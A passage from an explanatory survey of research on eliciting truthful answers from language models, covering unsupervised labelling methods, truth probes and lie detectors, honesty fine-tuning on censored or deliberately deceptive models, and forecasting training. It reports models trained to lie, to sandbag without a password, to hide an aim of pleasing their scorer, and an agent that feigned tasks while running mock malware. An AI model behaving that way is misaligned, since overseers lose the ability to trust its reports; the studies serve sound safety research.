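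2. Remove contradictions. If two solutions to a problem give different numbers, for example, keep the one in which the model is more confident and label the other false.
3. Put eight of these labelled questions in the prompt, half of them true and half false, and have the model label a new batch.
4. Remove contradictions again and repeat with more examples in the prompt.

The method recovered 83% to 100% of the performance gap between prompts without examples and prompts with many correctly labelled examples. Repeated fine-tuning on labels it produced recovered 91% to 99% of the gap between an untrained model and one trained on correct labels.

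ICM needs much more compute than the simpler method. To score a change, ICM runs the model once for every example it has already labelled, so labelling *n* examples takes at least about *n*²/2 runs, or 2 million for 2,000 examples. The simpler method's compute grows only in proportion to *n*. The researchers needed hours on four H200 chips to label 256 examples with ICM, while the simpler method labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

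They also had trouble reproducing ICM. With the published code and settings that the original researchers confirmed, label accuracy on the helpfulness task rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled 256 examples. As in weak-to-strong training, stopping at the peak would require correct labels.

The 90.9% figure for common misconceptions is also probably too high for a method without labels, because Shrivastava and colleagues found that the consistency check in that task relied on the correct labels. The check required answers to the same question to share a predicted label whenever they shared a correct one. For example, if four wrong answers name four different cities and the model labels one false, the check makes it label the other three false too.

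Even examples with random labels closed 53% to 93% of the gap when used in prompts. Random labels contain no information about which answers are true, but the examples still show the task and the form the answer should take. This agrees with Hase's estimate that examples with trivial content accounted for about half the improvement on science questions. Closing most of the gap on these tasks is therefore weak evidence that a method has identified which answers are true. With about 30,000 training examples instead of 2,000, correct labels raised accuracy by roughly another ten points, while the unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing or collapsed. The researchers attribute this to larger training runs teaching the model something new as well as eliciting what it already has.

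### Coherent labels that are wrong

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explains theoretically why these methods work. It treats ICM and the repeated use of a model's own predictions as approximate ways to find the most coherent set of answers, meaning the set that the pretrained model gives the highest joint probability. Describing a set with probability P takes −log₂ P bits in a code based on the model's probabilities, so the most coherent set also has the shortest description. The paper shows that this approach succeeds when the pretrained model already closely approximates the process that produces the right answers.

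This is close to the optimists' argument that honest answering is the simplest rule, and it shares the weakness that human beliefs may have a short description too. If English speakers with a dictionary labelled a hundred French exclamations by their literal meaning, their labels would be consistent and would predict one another well. Shrivastava and colleagues say their methods may fail for this reason when a human belief is consistent, salient and wrong, and they see no strong reason to expect the methods to produce superhuman answers.

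There is already evidence that searching for coherent answers can recover a point of view. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses ICM to answer survey questions as a given kind of person would, such as someone from Nigeria. For the three personas on which this worked worst, the researchers collected human answers to the four questions with the least certain labels, held those answers fixed and ran the search again. Accuracy rose substantially, by 33% for Nigeria, while coherence fell, which shows that the most coherent answers had not been the most accurate.

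Trainers could use a few labels on checkable questions to choose between coherent sets of answers, but the labels help only if the sets disagree about some question that people can check. The labels could rule out answers that depend on whether the question mentions a window, but not a human simulator's answers. Canavan and colleagues also found that combining labels on easy questions with unsupervised probes was unreliable in their stress tests.

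## Whether the model learns truth or a feature that goes with it

In any set of checkable questions, the correct answers will have more in common than being correct. They may be shorter than the wrong ones, sound more like ordinary written English, or agree with the person asking. If such a feature picks out the right answer every time, the labels can't show whether the model has learned to follow the feature or the truth. A human simulator, for example, follows what people would accept. To find out which one carries over to new questions, researchers have to test the model on questions where the two pick out different answers.

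### Sixty-nine changes of question

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, ran the first broad test of this kind. They trained LLaMA models with up to 30 billion parameters to judge which of two responses follows an instruction better. Each model trained on one kind of instruction and then judged responses to another. Clymer and colleagues built 69 of these changes, or distribution shifts, in eight categories:

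| Category | Example of a shift |
|---|---|
| Skill | From programming to American history |
| Difficulty | From easy matrix puzzles to hard ones |
| Quality | From comparing bad code with worse code to comparing better code |
| Similarity to ordinary text | From normal Python to Python with altered rules |
| Encoding | From English to Spanish |
| Context | From answering mathematics questions to writing them |
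| Unwanted personas | From general instructions to questions that invite typically human mistakes |
| Spurious cues | From tasks where the better response is shorter to tasks where it is longer |

The shifts in the top six categories are large but don't target any particular mistake, and the models handled many of them well. A model trained on easy matrix puzzles scored 75% on much harder ones. (The paper calls this figure accuracy in one place and a share of the model's ability in another.) A model trained to judge Python programs chose the better answer to questions about American history 84% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

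The shifts in the bottom two categories test for specific failures, and the same kind of training often failed on them. In one set, each instruction mentions a reward for disobeying it. For example, an instruction might ask for an animal that barks, forbid capital letters, and add that a reply in capitals would earn $100. Models trained on general instructions often preferred the disobedient reply. They may have been predicting what a person in a story would do, which usually agrees with the instruction when there is no reward for disobeying.

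These are some of the results for the 30-billion-parameter model, in per cent.

| Trained on | Tested on | Before training | After training | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Common misconceptions | 40.7 | 58.8 | 93.9 |
| Programming | Requests for a wrong answer | 18.4 | 42.4 | 95.2 |
| Mathematics | Rewards for disobedience | 48.3 | 45.6 | 91.9 |
| Matrix puzzles | Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer | 36.8 | 13.2 | 100.0 |
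| Matrix puzzles | Questions that tempt a model to pander | 51.6 | 94.4 | 96.8 |

Training on matrix puzzles brought models close to solving one of these tests but made them much worse at another, so a single success is weak evidence of what a model has learned. A model that always prefers the true answer fails when asked for a wrong one, but trainers who want the truth might not mind this failure to follow instructions. The result on common misconceptions should worry them more, because on those questions the truth differs from what many people believe.

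### Correcting for what the model already shows

In place of the gap recovered, Clymer and colleagues use two measures:

elicitation = S / T

differential elicitation = (S − Z) / T

S is the accuracy after training on other questions, T is the ceiling, and Z is the accuracy of the untrained model, which picks the response it assigns higher probability as text. For programming and common misconceptions, elicitation is S / T = 58.8 / 93.9 = 63%, while differential elicitation is (S − Z) / T = (58.8 − 40.7) / 93.9 = 19%. The gap recovered would be (S − Z) / (T − Z) = (58.8 − 40.7) / (93.9 − 40.7) = 34%. Differential elicitation is lower than the gap recovered because it divides by the whole ceiling, so even a method that reaches the ceiling scores below 100% unless the untrained model's accuracy is zero.

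Some of the ceilings may partly reflect newly learned skills. After training on logic puzzles about the densities of materials, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 99% of the hard ones. Clymer and colleagues suspect that it learned a new routine for solving them.

The benchmark consists of 15 varied shifts, selected because ordinary fine-tuning did badly on them. A method that reached the ceiling on all of them would get a differential elicitation of 48%. Random guessing got −1%, ordinary fine-tuning got 4%, and the best method got 12%, a quarter of the maximum. The best method classifies responses by the difference between the average activations for good and bad ones, much like the simple truth probe described earlier. Its accuracy was close to chance or worse on 6 of the 15 shifts.

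Much of the best method's advantage comes from a single shift, in which the better response is always the shorter one in training and always the longer one in the test. Ordinary fine-tuning gained nothing over the untrained model here, while the best method gained 63 points of differential elicitation. But guessing at random would have gained 52, because the untrained model was nearly always wrong. Most of the improvement therefore came from no longer preferring short responses, which doesn't require understanding instructions. On common misconceptions, ordinary fine-tuning gained 25 points and the best method gained 15.

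Trainers may be able to fix some of these failures with a few examples of the target kind, though someone has to know the right answers to those examples. In one test of pandering, replacing 6 of the 650 training examples with examples of the target kind greatly raised accuracy. The preference for short responses, however, persisted even when a tenth of the training examples contradicted it.

### Salience as an explanation

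The fine-tuned models tended to make the same mistakes as the untrained model. Across the 69 shifts, their accuracy correlated with the untrained model's (r = 0.7). The 30-billion-parameter model agreed with the untrained model's choice on 70% of test examples but chose the better response on only 66%. After training, it was therefore slightly better at picking the more probable text than at picking the response that follows the instruction.

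Clymer and colleagues found only weak support for the explanation that the models learned to prefer the more probable response because it was usually also the better one in training. If that were so, the models should have relied on probability more when it worked better in training, but the relationship was weak (r = 0.2). Clymer and colleagues suggest instead, on evidence they describe as weak, that models learn features more readily if those features are common in the text they first trained on. Helpful and agreeable people appear often in that text, so a model may already represent them strongly.

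Optimists expect training to find honest answering because it is a simple rule. If this explanation is right and training finds whatever is most salient, the model might instead learn another prominent feature that fits the labels.

In these experiments, larger models did better on the shifts that were merely large, but on average they did no better on the shifts designed to expose a wrong feature, and they repeated the untrained model's mistakes more often. The models all date from 2023 and their sizes differed by at most about a factor of ten, so the trend may not hold for current models.

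### A professor's opinion and a politician's party

GENIES is about following instructions, but in February 2026 Canavan and colleagues studied truth directly, using Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They compared several prompting methods, several probes that need no labels, and the easy-to-hard probe described earlier, which learns from comparisons of numbers. They thought earlier tests were too easy because truth was the most salient feature, about half the statements were true, and every question had an answer. They built datasets that each removed one of these advantages.

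To make other features compete with truth, they started with school mathematics problems. Each problem came with two solutions written by language models, one right and one wrong, and the method had to judge whether the first was more correct than the second. They then added one of three features to a solution chosen at random:

- **Agreement.** The prompt mentions that a professor gave a particular answer, which matches the chosen solution.
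- **Punctuation.** The chosen solution has extra marks, such as exclamation points.
- **Tense.** The chosen solution is in the past or future tense.

Since the choice was random, none of these features helped identify the correct solution. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the prompt included the professor's opinion. Most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when the punctuation was altered, and within 2 points when the tense was altered.

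The drop for the professor's opinion is only partly a fault. These methods had to judge each solution without writing out any reasoning. A model that can't do the arithmetic that way might reasonably give some weight to the professor's opinion, so its best answer, given what it could work out, might agree with his.

The experiment on politics does not have this problem. It uses statements rated by the fact-checking website PolitiFact, each labeled for factual correctness and for political leaning. The two labels are uncorrelated, and only the prompt specifies which one to judge. When the prompt was about political leaning, every method's answers followed political leaning. When it was about factual correctness, nearly every method's answers still matched the political labels more closely than the factual ones. The exceptions were methods that combine many probes.

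The model's ignorance may explain part of this result. A model with 8 billion parameters may not know whether a claim about a state budget is true, but it can often recognise a party's way of talking. A method that returned the model's honest judgement, however, would show uncertainty about such a claim instead of sorting it by party. The easy-to-hard probe was trained on comparisons of two numbers, which don't connect truth with politics, yet its scores on political statements followed political leaning. A probe can therefore respond to an unwanted pattern in the target questions even when trainers have removed every such pattern from the training questions.

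The same thing happened with comments from news sites. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, all but one of the methods tracked toxicity about as well as, or better than, sexual explicitness.

Canavan and colleagues suggest that political leaning and toxicity are more salient to the model than factual correctness and explicitness. This fits the results, but they inferred which features were salient largely from which ones the methods followed. To predict a failure, trainers would need a separate measure of salience, such as how much of the variation in a model's activations each feature accounts for.

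### Mostly safe examples

When people look for rare problems, nearly all their examples will be harmless, so nearly every claim that an example is harmful will be wrong. This is a problem for methods such as contrast-consistent search, which average the activations for the "True" and "False" versions of the claims separately and subtract each average from its own group. If every claim in the training set is wrong, every "True" version is a false statement and every "False" version is a true one. Subtracting the averages should then remove the difference between truth and falsehood along with the difference between the two words.

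Canavan and colleagues tested this with mathematics and computer commands. On mathematics, the label-free probes did at least as well when every training solution was wrong as when half were, which surprised the researchers. The probes did much worse when every solution was right.

The commands came from an earlier experiment in which GPT-4o mini worked through computing tasks. In the safe sequences it tried to do the task, while in the malicious ones it only pretended to and instead downloaded and ran a harmless stand-in for malware. This gave 3,438 ten-step sequences, about two safe for every malicious one. The tasks in the test set did not appear in training. The researchers then varied the share of safe sequences in the training set.

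When 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe reached an AUROC above 0.75. That probe learns only from comparisons of numbers, such as "eight is larger than five", so the mix of commands doesn't affect it. It reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter model, although another method reached 0.75 with the smaller model when the training set was balanced. These results are consistent with the hope that easy-to-hard probes improve with model size, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

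An AUROC of 0.87 would still leave people with a lot of checking. If the probe's scores for safe and malicious sequences follow two bell curves of equal width, it could catch about 79% of malicious sequences while wrongly flagging about 21% of safe ones. Among 10,000 sequences of which 100 are malicious, it would flag about 79 malicious and 2,080 safe sequences, so fewer than 4% of the flagged sequences would be malicious.

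The label-free methods did poorly on commands even with a balanced training set. In their summary of the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) attribute this to other salient features, such as length. The dataset also has an accidental cue. A weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and none in the malicious ones, so a method might partly be detecting that model's style.

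### Questions without an answer

The model will have no way to know the answer to some target questions. In the French case, a sentence may be too short to show whether its author is sad or angry. The model should then express doubt so that people don't rely on a guess.

Canavan and colleagues imitated this situation by mixing solutions to math problems with political claims, such as the claim that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental. They used a language model to write a question for each claim, so that both kinds of item had the same form, and to remove anything with an objective answer. A good method would give correct solutions very high scores, wrong solutions very low scores, and political claims middling scores.

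They measured this by comparing how widely the scores spread:

relative confidence = ½V / (½V + ½W + ¼d²)

V is the variance of the scores on mathematics, W is the variance of the scores on politics, and d is the difference between the two averages. Some invented values show how it behaves:

| V (mathematics) | W (politics) | d | Relative confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 50% |
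| 4 | 0 | 4 | 33% |

In the top row, the method gives every political claim the same score, near the middle of the scale. In the middle row, its scores are as confident for political claims as for mathematical ones. In the bottom row, it gives every political claim the same score, but far from the middle, because it has learned to distinguish politics from mathematics.

Some methods reached an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics, but every method that used no labels for these questions had a relative confidence below 60%. According to Canavan and colleagues, some label-free methods failed by separating mathematics from politics, while others treated political claims like ordinary facts. The prompting method described earlier, which feeds the model's own predictions back to it as examples, marked every liberal answer as correct.

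A model that answers political questions confidently might have learned what a certain kind of person would say, or it might represent the view the same way it represents facts. These results don't show which. Either way, people who saw only the scores couldn't tell which answers rest on knowledge.

### Mixing methods and averaging probes

Canavan and colleagues trained a probe to be both consistent on the hard questions and correct on the easy ones. They hoped that label-free methods and labels on easy questions would make up for each other's weaknesses.

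They also combined 128 or 256 probes, in the hope that at least some would track the truth. Some of these sets consisted of random probes, and others of the directions along which the activations vary most. The researchers set the weights in two ways. One was by consensus, reversing any probe that disagreed with the rest more than half the time. The other gave each probe a weight based on its AUROC on the easy questions, A:

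weight ∝ e^((A − 0.5) / 0.1)

A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on the easy questions gets e⁴, or about 55, times the weight of a probe that guesses at random. But if the other 255 probes all guess, the good one still has only 55 / (55 + 255) = 18% of the total weight. A probe that is good at comparing numbers may also fail on political facts. If probes are instead weighted by consensus and most of them respond to one salient feature, they will outweigh those that respond to truth.

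Combining the high-variance directions prevented interference from political leaning on the PolitiFact statements, but not from toxicity on the news comments. No combination worked reliably on all the datasets. Sorting activations into clusters before subtracting averages, a remedy proposed for this problem, made little or no difference when the prompt included the professor's opinion.

These experiments leave out much of what trainers would do in practice. Canavan and colleagues did not test fine-tuning or any weak-to-strong method, and none of their methods let the model reason in words before answering. Reasoning could matter a lot in mathematics, where a model that works out the answer has less need of a professor. Fine-tuning seems less likely to improve the results, given its results on GENIES. Some of the datasets are also artificial. Real questions seldom switch between arithmetic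 and gun rights, and the switch itself misled some methods.

### Training examples that pull truth and other features apart

When truth and another feature agree on every training example, trainers can add examples on which they disagree. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a game. The prompt tells a model a secret number, 0 or 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for it, and the model should tell allies the true number and rivals the other one. In conversations with allies, the true number and the answer the game requires are always the same, so a probe fitted only on those conversations could be detecting either one. Jayabahu calls this "perfect aliasing".

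With rivals, the true answer and the required answer are opposites, so a probe that detects the required answer will rank the true numbers backwards. In a model trained by reward until it deceived every rival, the probe's average AUROC on conversations with rivals was 0.006 at the final layer. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000, but it had about twice as many examples, and it may only be detecting a copy of the number stated in the prompt. The comparison still shows that the information was present when the first probe ranked almost everything backwards.

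von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found similar confusions in probes from earlier research. They made models play characters who deny plain facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They then placed true and false answers after the same instruction to play the character, and tested whether each probe could still tell them apart.

They also built three tests in which truth goes against another feature. In one, false answers are more probable as text. In another, the character believes the falsehood. In the last, the false answer obeys an instruction and the true one does not: asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model gives either "[11]" or "(13)". These are AUROCs for Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters:

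| What the probe learned from | Same character | Against probability | Against the character's belief | Against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same facts in a chat | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Simple facts in a chat, plus instructions to answer wrongly | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

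The top two probes were trained on statements about cities and Spanish words, which people can check. Both scored far below chance when truth conflicted with obedience, so they ranked false statements that followed the user's instructions above true statements that didn't. In ordinary training examples, a true statement also does what the user asked, so the examples don't separate truth from obedience.

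The probe in the bottom row is the researchers' own. They added questions with an instruction to always give the wrong answer, and labelled the answers by whether they were correct. Its perfect scores on the last three tests are unsurprising, because the researchers designed its training set with those features in mind. Its score when the model plays a character is better evidence, since its training set included no such characters. It also stayed at 0.900 or above on two other models.

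The remedy depends on knowing which features to separate. With the newest model tested, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three special tests but scored 0.171 on characters, which suggests some other feature was distorting its results. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) offers encouraging evidence for training on a broad range of examples, since a probe trained on every kind of truth and lie in its collection did well on all of them. But probes trained only on flattering lies did not transfer to ordinary true and false statements.

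Truth is harder to separate from what people would accept. A model can simulate a better-informed person and so fit labels that most people would get wrong, as in the vault example.

### Silent failure

The researchers found all of these failures because they had the correct answers. In real use, they would have no correct answers for the target questions, and the probe would keep producing scores that look normal. Canavan and colleagues give the example of looking for AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. If the method follows the wrong feature, the failure may stay "silent until the method fails catastrophically".

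Testing on more questions like those used in training does not help distinguish truth from a feature that goes with it. In one of Jayabahu's experiments, two probes each got a perfect score on new conversations with allies. On the same conversations with rivals instead, one had an AUROC of 0.986 and the other 0.080. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found the same problem in the choice of layer. Probes trained on simple statements were almost perfect from the fourth layer on, but up to the tenth they got negated versions of the statements almost exactly backwards. Mallen and colleagues' rule of taking the earliest layer that does nearly as well as the best could easily select one of these layers.

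Disagreement between probes can reveal an error without any labels. Anyone who ran both of Jayabahu's probes on the conversations with rivals would have seen them contradict each other and known that at least one was wrong. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the probes are right, because they may share the same error. Nearly all of Canavan and colleagues' methods leaned towards politics when the prompt asked about facts, so comparing them could have made the wrong answers look well supported.

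## Whether the method reaches misleading models and questions with no known answer

Trainers most need this method when a model knows an answer but gives a different one, and when nobody has an answer to compare with the model's. Suppose again that a model says the character at the broken window is pleased. If it never learned what "C'est du joli !" means, there is nothing to elicit. If it knows the phrase is a reproach and says "pleased" anyway, training it to be honest might help. If testers can't tell whether the model is ignorant or dishonest, they can't tell what it means when the training fails.

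Researchers usually tell ignorance from dishonesty by asking a model the same question twice, first neutrally and then in a situation that gives it a reason to lie. Anthropic has done this with scenarios from *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which found that most leading models did well on tests of truthfulness but had a substantial tendency to lie under pressure. Asking twice works only if the model answers the neutral question honestly. A human simulator would give the same wrong answer both times, and researchers would attribute the error to ignorance.

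### Models that censor their answers

Chinese developers train their models to censor some political subjects, which gives researchers an example of concealment they didn't have to build. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies two Qwen3 models, with 32 and 8 billion parameters. When asked about the treatment of Uyghurs, the larger model usually stated falsehoods but occasionally gave an accurate account, so it had evidently learned the facts.

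To build the test, the researchers had another model write 960 questions on 12 subjects, such as Falun Gong and the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. They kept the 100 that the larger Qwen model answered least accurately, using 10 to tune their methods and 90 for the test. GPT-4.1 mini, which answers such questions accurately, then answered each one 20 times. The researchers split these answers into single claims and kept the claims that appeared at least three times and were judged correct by another model. This left more than 1,500 facts to look for.

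The researchers compared methods that supply no information about the censored subjects, so any extra facts in the answers must come from what the model already knew. Some methods changed only the prompt. The researchers told the model to be honest, wrote the opening words of its reply, or showed it 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions. They also dropped the chat format and had the model continue a plain text in which an "unbiased AI" answers the question. Other methods changed the model's activations or weights.

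Honesty fine-tuning is the closest of these to training on checkable questions. Each training example includes a reply that may be deceptive, because the model's instructions sometimes encourage deception. The user then asks whether the reply was fully honest and unbiased, and the model learns to answer truthfully. Whoever prepares the example can check this answer because they can see the instructions.

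In the table, the honesty score is another model's rating, from 0 to 100, of the accuracy and completeness of single answers. The other columns give the percentage of facts that the tested model stated more often than it contradicted across ten answers to each question.

| Method | Honesty score, 32B | Facts stated, 32B | Honesty score, 8B | Facts stated, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8 | 68.8 | 17.2 | 26.5 |
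| Instruction to be honest or neutral | 52.3 | 76.1 | 19.8 | 26.9 |
| Honesty fine-tuning | 52.0 | 77.3 | 40.2 | 73.2 |
| 16 truthful answers in the prompt | 66.1 | 85.9 | 25.8 | 49.7 |
| Plain text instead of chat | 62.9 | 85.1 | 34.8 | 60.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, for comparison | 94.0 | 97.8 | 94.0 | 97.8 |

Honesty carried over to the censored subjects, especially in the smaller model. If GPT-4.1 mini's score is the ceiling, fine-tuning closed (73.2 − 26.5) / (97.8 − 26.5) = 65% of the gap in facts for the smaller model and 29% for the larger one. On the honesty score for single answers, it closed only 30% and 18%. The ceiling is generous because GPT-4.1 mini supplied the facts. After fine-tuning, 37% of the smaller model's answers still contradicted at least one fact, down from 45%, as did 33% of the larger model's, down from 37%.

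Some of the improvement may have little to do with honesty. Fine-tuning on ordinary chat also made the models more truthful, though less so than the honesty data, and filling the prompt with ordinary chat helped too. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that several of their best methods work by weakening the model's ability to conceal information. If so, a model trained more thoroughly to conceal information might reveal much less. They also chose the fine-tuning data by its results on the ten tuning questions, whose answers they knew, but trainers would not have answers to check against for real target questions.

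The prompting methods worked on much larger models too. DeepSeek-R1's honesty score rose from 15.3 to 82.6 when it continued plain text and to 76.9 when its prompt included truthful answers. The researchers did not try fine-tuning on models of this size.

The Qwen models were also fairly good at recognising their own falsehoods. When the researchers presented an answer as another model's work, the larger model judged it with a balanced accuracy of 86%, and the smaller one with 83%. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on truthful answers and on untruthful ones, so guessing gives 50%.) But when a user asked the smaller model whether its last reply had been inaccurate or biased, its balanced accuracy was 34%, meaning it answered yes more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones. Falsehoods are easier to detect when the model contradicts them in another setting.

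### Models that developers made dishonest

Wang and colleagues tested a wider range of dishonesty in their 2025 evaluation at Anthropic. They used no labels or demonstrations from the test settings, so any honesty they produced had to carry over from unrelated examples. In a typical example, a prompt tells the model to act as a car mechanic and play down dangerous faults. When the user asks whether it has any deceptive goals, the model learns to admit what its instructions say.

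This fine-tuning raised the average honesty rate over five settings from 27% to 52%. Adding a prompt that asks for complete honesty raised it to 65%. The average hides large differences:

| What the model conceals | Why it conceals it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that are awkward for a role, such as campaign worker | The prompt gives it the role | Honesty near or above 80% with the best method |
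| The right answer to a multiple-choice question | The user says they mean harm | Honesty near or above 80% with the best method |
| An instruction written in a simple cipher | Fine-tuning | Honesty near or above 80% with the best method |
| Its skill in mathematics | Fine-tuning to do worse without a password | Best method recovered 58% of the unlocked model's performance |
| Its aim of pleasing the system that scores it | Fine-tuning to hide the aim | Honesty of 36% with fine-tuning, 10% with prompting |

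Fine-tuning on code, ordinary instructions or web text had a clearly smaller effect, so the models were not simply forgetting how they had learned to lie. But some of the tests resemble the training examples. In both the examples and the setting with assigned roles, a prompt pushes the model to deceive, and the model has to resist it to be honest. The method did worst on questions about a hidden aim, which are closer to what people would want to ask an advanced AI.

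The researchers also gave the model a separate persona that was meant to always be honest, and trained only that persona on the honesty data. This worked no better than training the ordinary assistant. The persona still lied sometimes, and training it to be honest made the ordinary assistant more honest too.

A model able to recognise tests could answer honestly only there.

### When nobody can tell what a model believes

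The poor result on the hidden aim is hard to interpret, because a model may not know its own aims well enough to report them. Wang and colleagues could not say what the highest attainable score was.

The password setting has a similar problem. A model that does mathematics badly without the password may be hiding its skill, or it may believe its wrong answers. When the researchers quoted solutions back to the model without the password, it distinguished right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.87, which suggests it could recognise the mistakes. They also had it write the user's next message, in which the user objected to 77% of the wrong solutions but also to 40% of the right ones.

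Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, doubt that most models of this kind are lying. A model that researchers have trained to say the sky is green lies only if it still believes the sky is blue. It may have come to believe the new claim, or it may produce the words as a reflex. They examined seven families of models that earlier researchers had trained to deceive, and for most they found only limited evidence that the model believed something other than what it said. They also found that Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) confessed to hidden aims and similar behaviour on 17% to 27% of questions, although nobody had trained it to have them. A confession is therefore weak evidence that honesty training has worked, unless researchers know the model had something to confess.

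They built 13 models whose beliefs are easier to establish. Each model mentions its secret in its written reasoning, denies it in its answer, and acts on it in new tasks. The researchers then tried four lie detectors on these models. When a prompt had asked for the lies, the detectors' median balanced accuracy was 81% to 85%. When the lies came from training, the three detectors that don't read the reasoning fell to between 50% and 65%. The one that does reached 82%, but it had an advantage because the researchers had used the reasoning to confirm the lies.

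Testing on lying models involves a circularity that affects honesty training too. To include a lying model in a test, researchers must first show that it believes something other than what it says, which is already a form of lie detection. The tests therefore favour liars that people can catch, and success on them is weaker evidence about models whose beliefs nobody can establish.

### Honest answers that are still poor

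An honest model can also be wrong. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a January 2026 post from a research fellowship at Anthropic, describes an imaginary chatbot in 1543 that has learned mostly from church texts and is asked whether Copernicus is right that the earth goes round the sun. A dishonest chatbot thinks he is probably right but says no to avoid giving offence. An honest one may also say no, because it believes the Pope. A truth-seeking one considers whether astronomical observations are better evidence than the Pope's word, and may change its mind.

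This matters most for conceptual, strategic and philosophical questions, where a model's first opinion may simply be the common one. Its best answer, if it has a better one, is something it still has to work out. The post describes seven ways of failing to do so:

| Failure | How the researchers measured it | How well the measure worked |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding conceptual confusion behind detail | Another model judged answers with the help of a debate | Correlation of about 0.6 with people's judgements |
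| Avoiding conclusions that may offend | The same judge | As above |
| Repeating common ideas | The same judge | As above |
| Confirmation bias | Whether the first opinion predicts how reasoning will change it | More bias goes with worse forecasts and reviews of papers |
| Hidden sycophancy | Whether reasoning gets worse when the user favours a wrong answer | It does get worse |
| Inconsistent beliefs | How well another model can predict one answer from the rest | Strong correlation with users' ratings of models |
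| Vague claims that nothing could disprove | Whether an answer helps another model predict what a web search will find | No correlation with users' ratings |

The measure of confirmation bias needs no correct answers. A reasoner who uses evidence properly can't know in advance which way it will move them, so on average their opinion after reasoning should equal their opinion before:

E[opinion after | opinion before] = opinion before.

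Suppose whenever a model starts at 80% it ends at 90% on average, and whenever it starts at 20% it ends at 10%. Its starting point then predicts the change. A straight line fitted to these changes has a slope of (0.1 − (−0.1)) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.33, while an unbiased reasoner would have a slope of zero. A slope of zero doesn't mean the opinions are true, because a model that never changes its mind would also have one.

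The measure of consistency correlates with ratings from LMArena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the one they prefer. This correlation is less reassuring than it seems, because the measure may reflect what people like.

When the researchers trained a model on one measure and tested it on another, the training was useless or harmful about half the time. Only two combinations gave substantial transfer, both within a single subject. Training for consistency on conceptual questions made a model less confused about them, and training for accuracy on forecasts made its forecasts more consistent.

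The design of the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before a conversation, was the only intervention that worked reliably across the measures, and its effect on forecasting was modest. The researchers scored forecasts with the **Brier score**, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. Averaged over eight models, scores ranged from 0.215 to 0.235 across prompts, while individual models ranged from 0.20 to 0.27. A crowd of people scored 0.15.

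Across the prompts, accuracy at forecasting had no correlation with accuracy at reviewing academic papers, so someone who chose a prompt because it improved forecasts had no reason to expect better reviews.

One kind of training gave large gains on unfamiliar subjects and measures. The researchers listed the considerations in a human answer and rewarded the model for the share of them it mentioned, without penalising it for adding others or reaching a different conclusion. This resembles Clymer's proposal to grade reasoning where nobody can grade the conclusion. The training seems to have made the model better at thinking of considerations, but not obviously better at judging them. The post describes the study as exploratory.

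### Training on forecasts

Forecasts are unusual training questions because nobody can be sure of the answer when the question is asked, but events later provide a correct label that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. If people expected one outcome and another happened, a human simulator is wrong and loses reward. But a model that tries to be right only about questions that events will settle would still do well in this training.

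A model's knowledge stops at some date, so trainers can train it to predict events that happened after that date instead of waiting for new ones. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used other models to turn about 248,000 news articles into 52,183 questions, such as who would become prime minister of a country by a given date. They removed questions that gave away the answer, because a model trained without this step got worse at forecasting.

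Their model, with 8 billion parameters, gives an answer and the probability q that it is right. Part of its reward is

1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right, and −q² if it is wrong.

This makes it costly to overstate confidence. Suppose the model's answer has a 60% chance of being right. If it reports 0.6, its expected reward is 0.6 × (1 − 0.16) − 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.36. If it reports 0.9, the expected reward is 0.6 × (1 − 0.01) − 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.27. Reporting the true chance always gives the most. The researchers added a reward for correct answers, because training on this score alone discouraged the model from exploring hard questions. Rewarding only correct answers made its calibration worse. (A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 70% are right.)

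The model matched much larger commercial models at forecasting events from May to August 2025, after its training data ended. Chandak and colleagues report that its calibration also improved on well-known benchmarks unrelated to forecasting.

Other experiments support this. *Future-as-Label* (2026) trained a model on artificial questions about real events, and the model also made better forecasts on 293 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site. In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), training on about 2,100 questions brought a small open model level with Claude Opus 4.5, by then an older model, with scores of 0.254 and 0.256. Calibration improved more, with error falling by 30% to 40% in every comparison. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) used a similar reward on ordinary questions and improved calibration on both familiar and new subjects, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning made it worse.

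A model's sense of how far to trust an answer therefore carries over best. This lets the model say when it doesn't know. It could also reduce models' overconfidence on questions without an answer, but researchers can measure calibration only where answers are known.

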